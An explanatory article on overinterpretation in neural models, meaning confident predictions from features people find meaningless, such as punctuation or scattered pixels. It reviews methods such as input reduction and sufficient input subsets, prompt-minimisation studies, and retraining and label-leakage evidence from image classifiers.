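# Overinterpretation in neural models: reliance on punctuation and other low-information features, and how it is detected

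## What overinterpretation is

Overinterpretation is a failure in which a machine-learning model makes a confident prediction from input features that a person would not recognise as relevant. These features may be scattered pixels in a photograph, fragments of words in a search query, or punctuation in a computer program. Researchers named the failure in work on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "ship" or "pizza". Others have since applied the name to language models and models that write code.

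A clear example comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model must pick out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. The paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important words from the question, without changing the model's answer, until only "did" was left. The model still correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

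Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction. It is often a poor guide to accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right, but the language models tested in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) were all overconfident, with low accuracy at high predicted probabilities. In the Tesla case, the confidence should have fallen because nobody can tell what the question is from "did" alone.

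This case is narrower than it looks because Feng and colleagues cut only the question and left the paragraph whole. A two-sentence paragraph contains few phrases that could answer any question. The model could still take "Colorado Springs" from the paragraph when only the word "did" remained of the question, and its confidence did not fall when the other words were removed.

### From photographs to code

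The term came two years later. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied it to a classifier that treats parts of a picture with "no semantically salient features" as strong evidence for a category. Semantically salient features are the parts a person would point to as the reason for the label, such as the wings of an aeroplane. The group presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

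Carter and colleagues' method uses masking, which means replacing part of an input with a neutral value so that the model cannot use it. They gave each masked pixel the mean value over all images, and kept masking until only a small set of pixels remained that still produced a confident prediction. MIT EECS's plain-language account, *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, illustrates why this is useful with the example of a self-driving car. If the smallest part of a photograph that the model needs to report a stop sign is a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign.

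When Carter and colleagues turned their definition into a test, they required that the surviving pixels not only be meaningless to people but also predict the label on new test images. Without this added requirement, a confident answer to nonsense might be a quirk of one network. They remark that Feng and colleagues had used a similar technique on text without checking whether the odd patterns were a statistical property of the dataset. The word "did" fits the definition of overinterpretation but is only a candidate under the stricter test, because Feng and colleagues did not show that such remnants predict answers across SQuAD.

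Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied the term to language models. They studied GPT, BERT and XLNet, along with models that find code matching a query, summarise code, or spot duplicate bug reports. In one example, a code-search model found the right snippet even though masking had left only a few letters of the query. Their definition keeps the 2020 wording, with "input" in place of image regions, but also counts any prediction that rests on an irrelevant relationship in the dataset. This makes it much broader, since it includes features that people can plainly see, such as the background snow that an earlier classifier used to tell wolves from huskies.

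Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025) applied the term to code generation in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word (such as "read" in "readFile"), a punctuation mark or a line break. For each token that a model generated, they looked for a rationale, the small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce it. They found that a small Python model, codeparrot-small, relied on structural and syntactic tokens far more often than on tokens such as loops and conditionals, and called this "a form of model overinterpretation". They also used the term for the low but persistent influence of punctuation, which they described as reliance on "low-information features".

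This is a looser claim than the one about images. The pixels that Carter and colleagues isolated were meaningless as a set, yet they were enough to produce the prediction. In Khati and colleagues' example, the rationale for the token "else" contains a line break and an equals sign, but it also contains "if", which any programmer would give as the reason for an "else". Finding that punctuation influences a prediction is much weaker evidence of overinterpretation than finding that punctuation alone is enough to produce it.

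(An unrelated use of the word also exists. In *Mind the Motions* (2025), a test of how well models read body language, over-interpretation means seeing psychological significance in a gesture that human annotators judged to have none.)

### Overfitting, adversarial examples and recognisable shortcuts

Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation can go undetected when a model is tested on data set aside from training. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere, so its accuracy drops on the test set. An overinterpreting model can remain accurate because a benchmark's training and test images come from the same source, and meaningless pixels have the same statistical link to the label in both. Carter and colleagues found that networks classified images with 95% of the pixels masked about as accurately as whole images. A high test score therefore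 does not show whether a model overinterprets, and the problem may appear only when the model is given images from a different source.

In overinterpretation, a model keeps its prediction even after so much of an image has been removed that a person can no longer recognize what it shows. This differs from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's prediction changes even though a person still sees the same meaning. Carter and colleagues stress that their method adds nothing to the image, since every remaining pixel keeps its original value.

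That contrast is fair but not exact. A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked out is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on, and models can be very confident on such inputs for reasons that have little to do with ordinary photographs. Feng and colleagues placed their reduced questions close to adversarial examples and classed them as "rubbish examples". This is an existing name for degenerate inputs that a person would assign to no category but that a model labels with high confidence. The second condition in the 2020 test is meant to check whether masked images reveal a real pattern in the data or only odd behaviour on unusual inputs.

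The concept closest to overinterpretation is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in a dataset without being what the task is meant to test. The best-known example comes from Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who helped train a skin-cancer classifier on 129,000 images. Novoa told The Daily Beast in 2017 that dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion only when it worries them. Images with rulers therefore showed cancer more often, and the algorithm became more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image included a ruler.

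Novoa's account is a recollection, but there is experimental evidence of a similar effect in another system. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 moles and melanomas, changing nothing else. Without scale bars, a commercially approved classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles. Four of the six bars cut that figure to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier flagged every harmless mole as a melanoma. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

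Carter and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the ruler is a case of overinterpretation. They use the dermatologists' ruler in their introduction to show how overinterpretation can arise, but when they compare their work with earlier studies, they distinguish it from findings about source tags and image padding because a person can interpret those cues. The narrower usage, which excludes such cues, is more useful. A ruler has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but anyone can see it, name it and work out why it predicts the diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues could therefore advise clinics to keep scale bars out of the images, whereas no comparable advice is possible for a scatter of pixels that no one can recognise. *DermArtifactDB*, a 2026 dataset of annotated skin images, has ruler markings as one of its seven labels for visual artefacts.

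### Three meanings of "low-information"

The phrase that Khati and colleagues apply to punctuation can mean at least three things. A feature may be meaningless to a person, who would say they learn little or nothing about the answer from it. It may be statistically unrelated to the answer, so that learning the feature doesn't change the probability of any answer (P(answer | feature) = P(answer)). Or it may be easy to predict from its context. The usual measure of this predictability is surprisal, which *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) defines as the negative log probability of a token given the text before it. In base 2, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 has about 0.015 bits.

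The full stop in "She closed the door." tells a reader almost nothing. But a language model's basic task is to predict the next token, and the full stop is very useful for that. A new sentence is likely to follow it, whereas without it the text might continue with "behind" or "and". The full stop is also not especially easy to predict, since the sentence could have continued. So it is low in information only in the sense that it adds little meaning for a reader. If a model is instead classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and both kinds of review end their sentences in the same way, the full stop is unrelated to the answer as well. But if the angry reviewers in the dataset prefer exclamation marks, the full stop becomes a usable clue, even though it still adds little meaning.

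Indentation in Python, a widely used programming language, comes apart in another way. Here are two programs that differ only in the four spaces before the last line:

```
total = 0
for x in [2, 3, 5]:
    total += x
    print(total)
```

```
total = 0
for x in [2, 3, 5]:
    total += x
print(total)
```

The first prints 2, 5 and 10, while the second prints only 10. Under *2.1.7 Indentation* in Python's official language reference, the whitespace at the start of a line determines how statements are grouped, so here it determines whether the print statement belongs to the loop. A programmer reads those spaces as part of the logic. The spaces on the line after the colon are almost completely predictable because the loop needs an indented body, but on the last line the programmer can choose whether to include the same four spaces.

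Predictability is therefore a property of a position in the text, not of a kind of token. *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write code for hardware design, supports this using entropy, a related measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. Closing keywords such as "end" had near-zero entropy, but the entropy of "begin" could be low in one place and high in another.

The leading spaces in the programs above matter to the programs' structure, though the spaces between words on a line may be negligible. *Entropy Gate* (2026), which presents a method for shortening prompts, does not make this distinction. It scores tokens by their supposed importance, with averages of 0.72 for keywords, 0.12 for punctuation and 0.03 for whitespace, and calls a period or a space "structurally negligible".

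In many other languages, indentation doesn't affect what a program does. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the optional spaces and line breaks from a short Java program, which reduced it from 60 tokens to 47 without changing its behaviour. Over large samples of files, the reduction was 14.7% for Java but only 4.0% for Python, where the grammar requires most of the layout. In their work on code generation, Khati and colleagues cite indentation as one of the "shallow syntactic cues" that their model favours over deeper logic, but the model was completing Python, where indentation determines part of the logic.

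In overinterpretation, a low-information feature is one that seems to a person to carry little information about the answer, though it may still be statistically useful to the model. In the image results, the remaining pixels meant little to people but predicted the label well.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A claim that a model relied on punctuation or stray pixels is an explanation of the model's behaviour, and an explanation can look good but be wrong. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which correctly report what the model used. Faithfulness comes in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction.

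Suppose a skin classifier calls a lesion malignant because there is a ruler in the image. A heatmap that highlights the lesion's ragged edge would be plausible but unfaithful. If the heatmap highlighted the ruler instead, it would be faithful, but a dermatologist might think it had a bug. Plausibility and faithfulness also diverged in the image-classifier experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Training methods that made explanations more plausible improved faithfulness less consistently, and one method made a model more robust against shortcuts but lowered its faithfulness score.

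Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation method should return nonsense, and that a method that favours what people expect to see will mislead them into thinking the model works as intended. This argument is sound, but a nonsensical explanation does not prove that the method is faithful, since a bad method can also produce one for a sensible model. Some explanation methods have produced the same output even after researchers randomised the model's weights, so that output cannot have explained the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

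Masking can confirm that the surviving pixels are enough for a confident prediction, since anyone can feed them back to the model and measure its confidence. But the model may also have used other pixels when it had the whole picture. Carter and colleagues found that two search procedures picked out different sets of pixels on the same dataset, and that both kinds of set were sufficient.

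## How to find the smallest input that keeps a prediction

To check whether a set of words or pixels is enough for a prediction, researchers mask everything else and run the model once. Finding the smallest such set is much harder, because an input with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a million for a 20-word sentence. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) describes the language-model version as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore add or remove features step by step, taking whichever step looks best at the time, and accept that the result may not be the smallest.

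An invented example makes the procedures easier to follow. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as negative or positive, and its input is "The film was slow ." Each token has a fixed score for "negative": 0 for "The", 0.3 for "film", 0.2 for "was", 1.5 for "slow" and 2.4 for the full stop. The classifier adds these to a starting value of −1 and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

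```
total      = −1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.4
confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.4))             = 0.97
```

A masked token adds nothing to the total. With only the full stop left, the total is 1.4 and the confidence in "negative" is 0.80. With every token masked, that confidence is 0.27, so the classifier's default answer is "positive".

### Input reduction

Input reduction is the method with which Feng and colleagues cut the question about Tesla down to "did". It defines a word's importance as the fall in confidence when that word is removed:

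```
importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)
```

Here x is the input, y is the model's original prediction, and f(y | x) is its confidence in that prediction. The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same.

In the invented review, removing the full stop lowers the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.73, so the full stop's importance is 0.24. The importance of "slow" is 0.10, and the other three words score about 0.01 or less. Input reduction deletes "The", "was", "film" and "slow", in that order, leaving only the full stop.

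The low figure for "slow" is a little misleading, because a word can have low importance when it is redundant, even if the model responds strongly to it. By itself, "slow" would raise the confidence from 0.27 to 0.62, but in the full sentence the full stop already brings the confidence close to 1, so "slow" adds little.

Measuring importance directly takes n runs of the model for a sentence of n words, and the whole reduction takes about n²/2 runs. Feng and colleagues instead estimated importance from the gradient, the rate at which the model's confidence changes as its input changes. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products estimates how far the confidence would fall if the word were removed. One forward and one backward run give this estimate for every word at once. Feng and colleagues report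 that both methods removed the same words.

Always deleting the least important word can miss a shorter result, so the study also used beam search, which follows several deletion paths in parallel. At each step it tries deleting each of the five least important words instead of only the least important one. The number of words tried falls once fewer than eight words remain, and reaches one at four words.

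Input reduction requires the prediction to stay the same, but the model's confidence can fall. One SQuAD paragraph describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, so the question no longer specified the team. The model gives separate confidences for the start and end of its answer, and both stayed at 0.88 or higher until the question read "Where did practice Super?" Deleting "Where" then lowered them to 0.40 and 0.50, but the step still counted as a success because the answer didn't change.

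A word's importance can also change abruptly during input reduction. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step, but deleting one other word made it the least important at the third. A heatmap of the original question would therefore have poorly predicted which words remained at the end.

### Sufficient input subsets

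Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, made confidence part of the target. They choose a threshold τ, such as 0.9, and look for a minimal set of features S that satisfies f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with everything outside S masked. This is a sufficient input subset, or SIS. The search has three stages:

1. Start with the whole input. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Continue until every feature is masked, and record the order.
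2. Start again with everything masked. Restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the first SIS.
3. Mask that SIS and repeat the search on the remaining features. Stop when they can no longer reach τ even all together.

The first stage runs to the end because the confidence can dip below τ and recover as more features are masked, so stopping at the first dip could leave a needlessly large set. The third stage produces sets that share no features, each of which is enough for the prediction on its own. If the model reaches τ even on a fully masked input, the method returns nothing, since no feature of that input accounts for the prediction.

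The SIS proof shows that masking any single feature of a sufficient input subset (SIS) brings the confidence below τ. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes a subset-minimal explanation, no smaller part of which is sufficient, from a cardinally minimal one, which has the fewest features of any sufficient explanation. Because the SIS proof covers only the removal of one feature at a time, it guarantees neither kind of minimality. For example, in the review "A good film, not bad", deleting only "not" or only "bad" might change a classifier's prediction to negative, but deleting both leaves "A good film", which could keep the prediction positive.

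For a simple additive model like the invented one, the procedure does find the smallest set. The first SIS contains just enough of the highest-scoring features to reach τ. The results for the invented review at four thresholds are below, with the confidence each set produces.

| Threshold τ | First SIS | Second SIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | full stop (0.80) | "slow" (0.62) |
| 0.70 | full stop (0.80) | "film was slow" (0.73) |
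| 0.75 | full stop (0.80) | none |
| 0.85 | "slow" and full stop (0.95) | none |

At a threshold of 0.75, the only SIS is the full stop, which looks like a clear case of overinterpretation. At 0.70, "film was slow" is also an SIS, and any reader would accept it as a reason for the label. At 0.85, the full stop is no longer enough without "slow". The classifier and the sentence are the same in every row, so a claim that a model "needs only the full stop" means little without the threshold. Thresholds vary widely in practice, from 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.85 for beer reviews in the 2018 paper to 0.99 for small photographs in the later work on overinterpretation.

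A sufficient feature need not be necessary. A feature is necessary if the confidence falls below τ when that feature alone is masked. At τ = 0.70 the full stop is sufficient but not necessary, because the confidence is 0.73 without it. At 0.75 it is both, and at 0.85 it is necessary but not sufficient. The word "slow", which a person would give as the reason for the label, is neither at 0.75, because the confidence is only 0.62 with that word alone and 0.87 without it. But "slow" does contribute to the classifier's confidence in the full sentence, so a meaningless SIS does not prove that the model ignores the meaningful features.

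Carter and colleagues found that masking inputs with zeros changed predictions more than masking them with average values, which suggests that a zero can act as a signal.

The paper's best evidence that SIS can recover real patterns comes from tests on 422 neural networks, each trained to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists have catalogued the short sequences that such proteins prefer, so the results could be checked. The subsets that SIS found were closer to the catalogued sequences than those from the other explanation methods tested. SIS can therefore return a meaningful pattern when a model has learned one, which means that this kind of search does not always produce nonsensical subsets.

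### Batched Gradient SIS

The number of model runs in the original search grows with the square of the number of features. With p features, the first round takes p runs, the next p − 1, and so on, for a total of about p²/2 to find one SIS. This is manageable for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide and high. Each has 1,024 pixels, so the search takes about 525,000 runs, which Carter and colleagues completed in 30 to 60 seconds per image. The search is much less manageable for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. At 299 by 299 pixels, an image has 89,401 features, and finding one SIS would take about 4 billion runs.

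For the 2020 paper on overinterpretation, the same four researchers changed the first stage of the search in two ways. First, they stopped testing pixels one by one and ranked them all by a gradient:

```
∇_M f(x ⊙ (1 − M))
```

M is a grid with a 0 for each visible pixel and a 1 for each masked one, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the grid pixel by pixel. The gradient estimates how the confidence would change if each pixel were masked slightly more. Masking the pixels with the highest gradient values should reduce the confidence least. The search masks these pixels in blocks of k = 100 instead of one at a time, so an image with p pixels needs about p/k gradient evaluations, or roughly 900 for an ImageNet image. A batch of 32 images took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

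The sets found by this faster procedure are only approximately minimal. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas masking removes a pixel completely, so the ranking is approximate. The procedure also adds pixels back in blocks of 100 when it builds the final set, and some in the last block may be unnecessary. Every set is still sufficient, because the procedure runs the model on it and checks that the confidence reaches τ, but its size is only an upper limit on the smallest number of pixels the model needs.

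The position of the surviving pixels calls for even more caution. For one CIFAR-10 network, the original search kept finding pixels along the bottom edge of the images. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how their program chose between pixels whose removal had equal effects. They added a tiny amount of random noise to break these ties, reran the search on 1,000 images, and found that the surviving pixels clustered nearer the centre. The pixels at the bottom were enough for the prediction, but the search had probably kept them because of its tie-breaking rule rather than anything about the network.

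### Greedy rationalization

A language model makes a new prediction at every token, and each prediction may depend on different parts of the text. Vafa and colleagues therefore look for a separate rationale for each prediction, which is the smallest set of earlier tokens that leaves the model's top prediction the same as with the full text.

Their procedure, greedy rationalization, works in the opposite direction from the other three. It starts with an empty context and tries each earlier token, keeping the one that gives the chosen token the highest probability. It then tries adding each remaining token to that one, and continues until the chosen token is the model's top prediction:

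```
next token to add = the k that maximises p(chosen token | rationale so far + k)
```

In one illustration, the model has to predict "bark", and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13, adding "The" gives 0.04, and adding "loud" gives 0.41, so "loud" joins the rationale.

Starting from an empty input saves computation because most runs use very short inputs. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, the computation per run grows with the square of the input length. If the final rationale has m tokens and the full context has t, the procedure takes m steps and tries up to t tokens at each. Each trial takes at most about m² computation, so the total is on the order of m³t. For a short rationale, this can be comparable to the roughly t² needed to run the model once on the whole text.

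Vafa and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after fine-tuning it to handle incomplete text. In one sentence about a Supreme Court ruling, the rationale for predicting "constitutionality" was "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". A person would also have left out "on Tuesday". The word "the" is unrelated to courts, but it helps the model predict that a noun may follow.

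A larger test used short passages that mention a country, digress for a sentence about a bad dream, and then call for the country's capital, along with passages built the same way around other word pairs. The greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens. On 40 passages where an exhaustive search was feasible, they averaged 1.2 times the length of the true minimum, compared with 2.6 to 7.4 times for six other methods, which rank tokens by gradients or attention weights. Every greedy rationale contained the word that determined the answer, such as the country's name. But 57% also contained at least one token from the irrelevant digression, so even nearly minimal rationales often included words a person would leave out.

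*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses a simpler measure, "minimal context length", which is how many of the most recent tokens a language model needs to predict the next token correctly and confidently. The search only has to find a length, because the tokens kept are always the most recent ones. The measure can therefore show that the last ten tokens were enough, but not which of them mattered.

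### Why adding and removing can disagree

In the original invented classifier, each token has the same effect regardless of which other tokens are present, so adding tokens and removing tokens lead to the same first set. In real models, features interact. Suppose that "was" and the full stop now add nothing on their own but add 3 together, and the other scores don't change.

With a threshold of 0.60, a search that adds tokens starts with "slow", reaches a confidence of 0.62 and stops. A search that removes tokens discards "The", "film" and then "slow", because removing either "was" or the full stop would lower the confidence more. It ends with "was" and the full stop, at a confidence of 0.88. Neither token meets the threshold alone, so the search can't shrink the set any further, even though "slow" alone would have met it. Both results are correct, but the first makes the classifier look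 sensible and the second makes it look as if it overinterprets.

With a threshold of 0.80, the advantage reverses. The search that adds tokens takes "slow" and then "film" and reaches a confidence of 0.69, which no single further token raises. It has to add a token that appears useless before it can complete the pair, so it ends with at least four tokens. The search that removes tokens still finds the pair.

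Carter and colleagues chose removal in 2018 because it always tests the remaining features together, so it is better at keeping combinations that work only as a whole. Vafa and colleagues argue for addition, saying that removal methods are inefficient and are not designed to find sufficient explanations. The first objection is fair for long texts, but the second doesn't apply to SIS, which accepts a set only if it reaches the threshold. Finding several disjoint subsets also makes the choice between removal and addition less important. In the altered example with a threshold of 0.60, SIS would mask "was" and the full stop and then find "slow" as its second set.

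The order of removal can matter as much as the direction. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted tokens from the example prompts of a Llama 3 model, keeping each deletion that improved its accuracy. Trying the tokens in random orders produced different prompts, and their accuracy differed considerably. A single run of such a search finds one of many sufficient sets.

### Minimal prompts for current language models

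Several studies from 2026 apply the same idea to prompts, mostly to make them shorter and cheaper to run. They check that the shorter prompt preserves the output or the accuracy, but do not require the model to stay confident in one prediction. They mainly measure redundancy, which is a weaker finding than overinterpretation.

Wang and colleagues had already shown that deleting words from a prompt can improve accuracy. With a well-known instruction to reason in steps, InstructGPT reached 81.5% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose to 86.7% when they cut words such as "this", "to be" and "have the", leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The shortened instruction is ungrammatical, but a person can still follow it.

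In *DiffuMask*, Zheng, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer prompts, each containing 32 solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Deleting one token at a time took between 10 hours and two days per prompt, so they trained a second model to predict which tokens to delete, and it shortened each prompt in under a minute. The average prompt fell from 5,399 tokens to 1,114, while accuracy went from 76.49% to 77.07%. Random deletion to a similar length gave an accuracy of 60.89%, so the choice of tokens mattered. In 600 of the 800 shortened prompts used to build the second model's training data, Zheng and colleagues had removed 27 of the 32 examples before deleting any single tokens, so the reduction of about 80% does not mean that four-fifths of the words in each solution were dispensable.

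In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite prompts instead of deleting parts of them. The average prompt shrank to 4–22% of its original length for Llama 3.1 8B and 17–25% for Qwen2.5 32B, depending on the method. The new outputs scored 0.88 to 0.90 against the originals on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. These results are weak evidence that ordinary prompts are mostly redundant, because AI models wrote the 60 prompts after the researchers asked them for text "so that it could be minimized", and BERTScore can miss an error that changes the answer. A rewritten prompt may also contain new words, so it can't show which of the original tokens the model used.

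*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses the method most similar to SIS, a software-testing technique called delta debugging. Programmers use it to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. It divides the input into pieces and tests whether one piece alone, or everything except one piece, still has the same effect. If neither works, it tries smaller pieces. It stops when no single remaining piece can be removed without losing the effect, which is the same guarantee that SIS offers. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies delta debugging to the descriptions an AI agent uses to choose a skill, but it removes whole clauses, so it cannot isolate a single comma.

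Alfageeh and colleagues started with a worked example of 1,749 characters that shows a model how to turn requests for Python functions into labelled constraints and logical expressions. They kept a deletion only if the model still produced the right expressions for two test inquiries, and did so again on a repeat run. Across six models and two settings for randomness, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. The losses differed between parts of the example:

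| Part of the worked example | Average share of characters removed |
|---|---|
| Notes on how a request relates to the previous one | 72.6% |
| Lists of constraints joined by "and" | 61.1% |
| Constraint labels, such as "C1" | 53.6% |
| Logical expressions | 50.6% |
| Text of the constraints | 45.5% |
| Request labels, such as "P1" | 42.6% |

Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that models keep the "logical skeleton" and discard prose and notes about relationships. The ranking is consistent with this, but the differences are modest. Reduction also removed half of the logical expressions, and the figures had standard deviations of 17 to 28 percentage points between runs. So many relationship notes may have been removed partly because the test compared only the logical expressions. The categories don't separate punctuation from words, so the results can't be used to determine whether punctuation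 was unusually likely to remain.

Most of the minimal prompts still worked on the model that produced them. At the less random setting, four of the six models matched their original output in all ten repeat runs. Of the 30 pairings of one model's prompt with a different model, 22 gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The shortest prompt, about 29 tokens from Llama 3.3 70B, averaged less than 50% on the other models, while one of about 90 tokens from Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7%. Alfageeh and colleagues infer that a heavily cut prompt depends on behavior specific to one model.

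## Whether the surviving features are real patterns: evidence from image classifiers

Suppose a search masks all but a few dozen scattered pixels of a photograph, and a network still labels it "ship" with 99% confidence. If those pixels belong to a real pattern in the dataset, the dataset is at fault, and any network trained on it might learn the pattern. If the network only behaves oddly when most of a picture is missing, that matters much less, because people rarely give classifiers such pictures in ordinary use.

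Carter and colleagues designed their image experiments to distinguish between these possibilities. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplane, ship and bird. The researchers trained three kinds of network, called ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. ResNet20 has 0.27 million adjustable parameters, while the other two each have more than 11 million.

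At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the sufficient input subsets covered on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of an image. For the main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept a fixed share of every image instead. They took the 5% of pixels that survived the masking longest, which is 51 out of 1,024, and set all the others to zero. These are the accuracies on test images:

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, no retraining | Selected 5%, after retraining | Random 5%, after retraining |
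|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

### Why the argument depends on retraining

The selection nearly guarantees the striking accuracy figures obtained without retraining. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the search looks for a choice that keeps the network confident in its original prediction. If the search succeeds, the predictions stay the same and accuracy hardly changes, whether or not the pixels are meaningful. The networks were also slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on whole images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Carter and colleagues read this as a sign of severe overinterpretation, but a search that favours high confidence could also produce it.

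Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks from scratch on only the selected pixels of the training images, with the true labels, and tested them on the selected pixels of the test images. There is no reason to expect a new network to share the old one's oddities, and masked images are not unfamiliar inputs for it because it was trained only on them. The retrained ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as a network trained and tested on whole images. They conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in CIFAR-10.

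Some of this is unsurprising, because even a scatter of pixels that looks like noise can hold a good deal of information about colour and layout. Given 51 pixels chosen at random from each image, a retrained network was still right about half the time, five times as often as by guessing. The evidence for the stronger claim is the further 40 or so percentage points of accuracy that the selected pixels add.

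### What people saw in the same pixels

Carter and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the patterns by asking four participants to classify 100 test images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels showing, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on the whole images. Colour probably explains why the participants beat guessing, since a patch of blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

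Only four people took part, but the gap between 19% and 95% is too large for the small sample to explain. The comparison is still uneven, because the participants had no practice with masked images, whereas the retrained networks had trained on tens of thousands, and the original networks were tested on pixels selected to suit those networks.

### The weaker result on ImageNet

For the larger photographs of ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the faster gradient-based search and kept 10% of the pixels. The Inception v3 network classified 77.2% of whole images correctly. After retraining on the selected pixels, it reached 71.4%, a loss they call small. But in their supplementary results, retraining on a random 10% gave 64.5%, so the selection added only about 7 percentage points. Under a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the true category is among the network's top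 five predictions, random pixels did slightly better than selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%).

A tenth of an ImageNet picture is almost 9,000 pixels, and a random scatter of that many can preserve a coarse version of the scene. So the ImageNet result mostly shows that photographs contain redundant information. The human test covered only CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much people could make out in the ImageNet subsets.

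The individual examples are also mixed. The pixels that were enough for a classifier to predict "pizza" followed the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Plates and bamboo are recognisable cues, like the dermatologists' ruler, so they are closer to shortcuts than to overinterpretation in the narrow sense.

Across 1,000 images, the sufficient pixels clustered along the borders, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method may have caused some of the clustering, because its gradient-based version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10.

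### Whether the selection gives away the label

Retraining removes one problem, but the positions of the surviving pixels may then reveal the class. The search chooses pixels that support the class the original network predicted. On the training images that prediction is nearly always the true label, because networks like these fit their training data almost perfectly. A new network could therefore learn which arrangements of pixels go with which class, and score well on the test images even if the colours carried no information about the class. A choice of 51 pixels from 1,024 can carry about 288 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

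*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this problem formally. A feature-selection method leaks the label if knowing that the method selected certain features changes the probability of a label beyond what their values imply. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, in an extreme case, a selector trained jointly with a classifier can encode the answer in its choice of a single feature. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that such jointly trained systems can still leak, and under more general conditions than earlier work had assumed. Carter and colleagues did not train their search to encode the answer, so any leak in their experiment would be accidental.

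Accidental leaks can be large. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) applied several standard methods for ranking pixels by importance to CIFAR-10 images and recorded only where the top-ranked pixels were. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these black-and-white masks alone. With the masks from one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network on whole photographs.

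Their analysis splits up the information that a retrained network can use:

```
I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)
```

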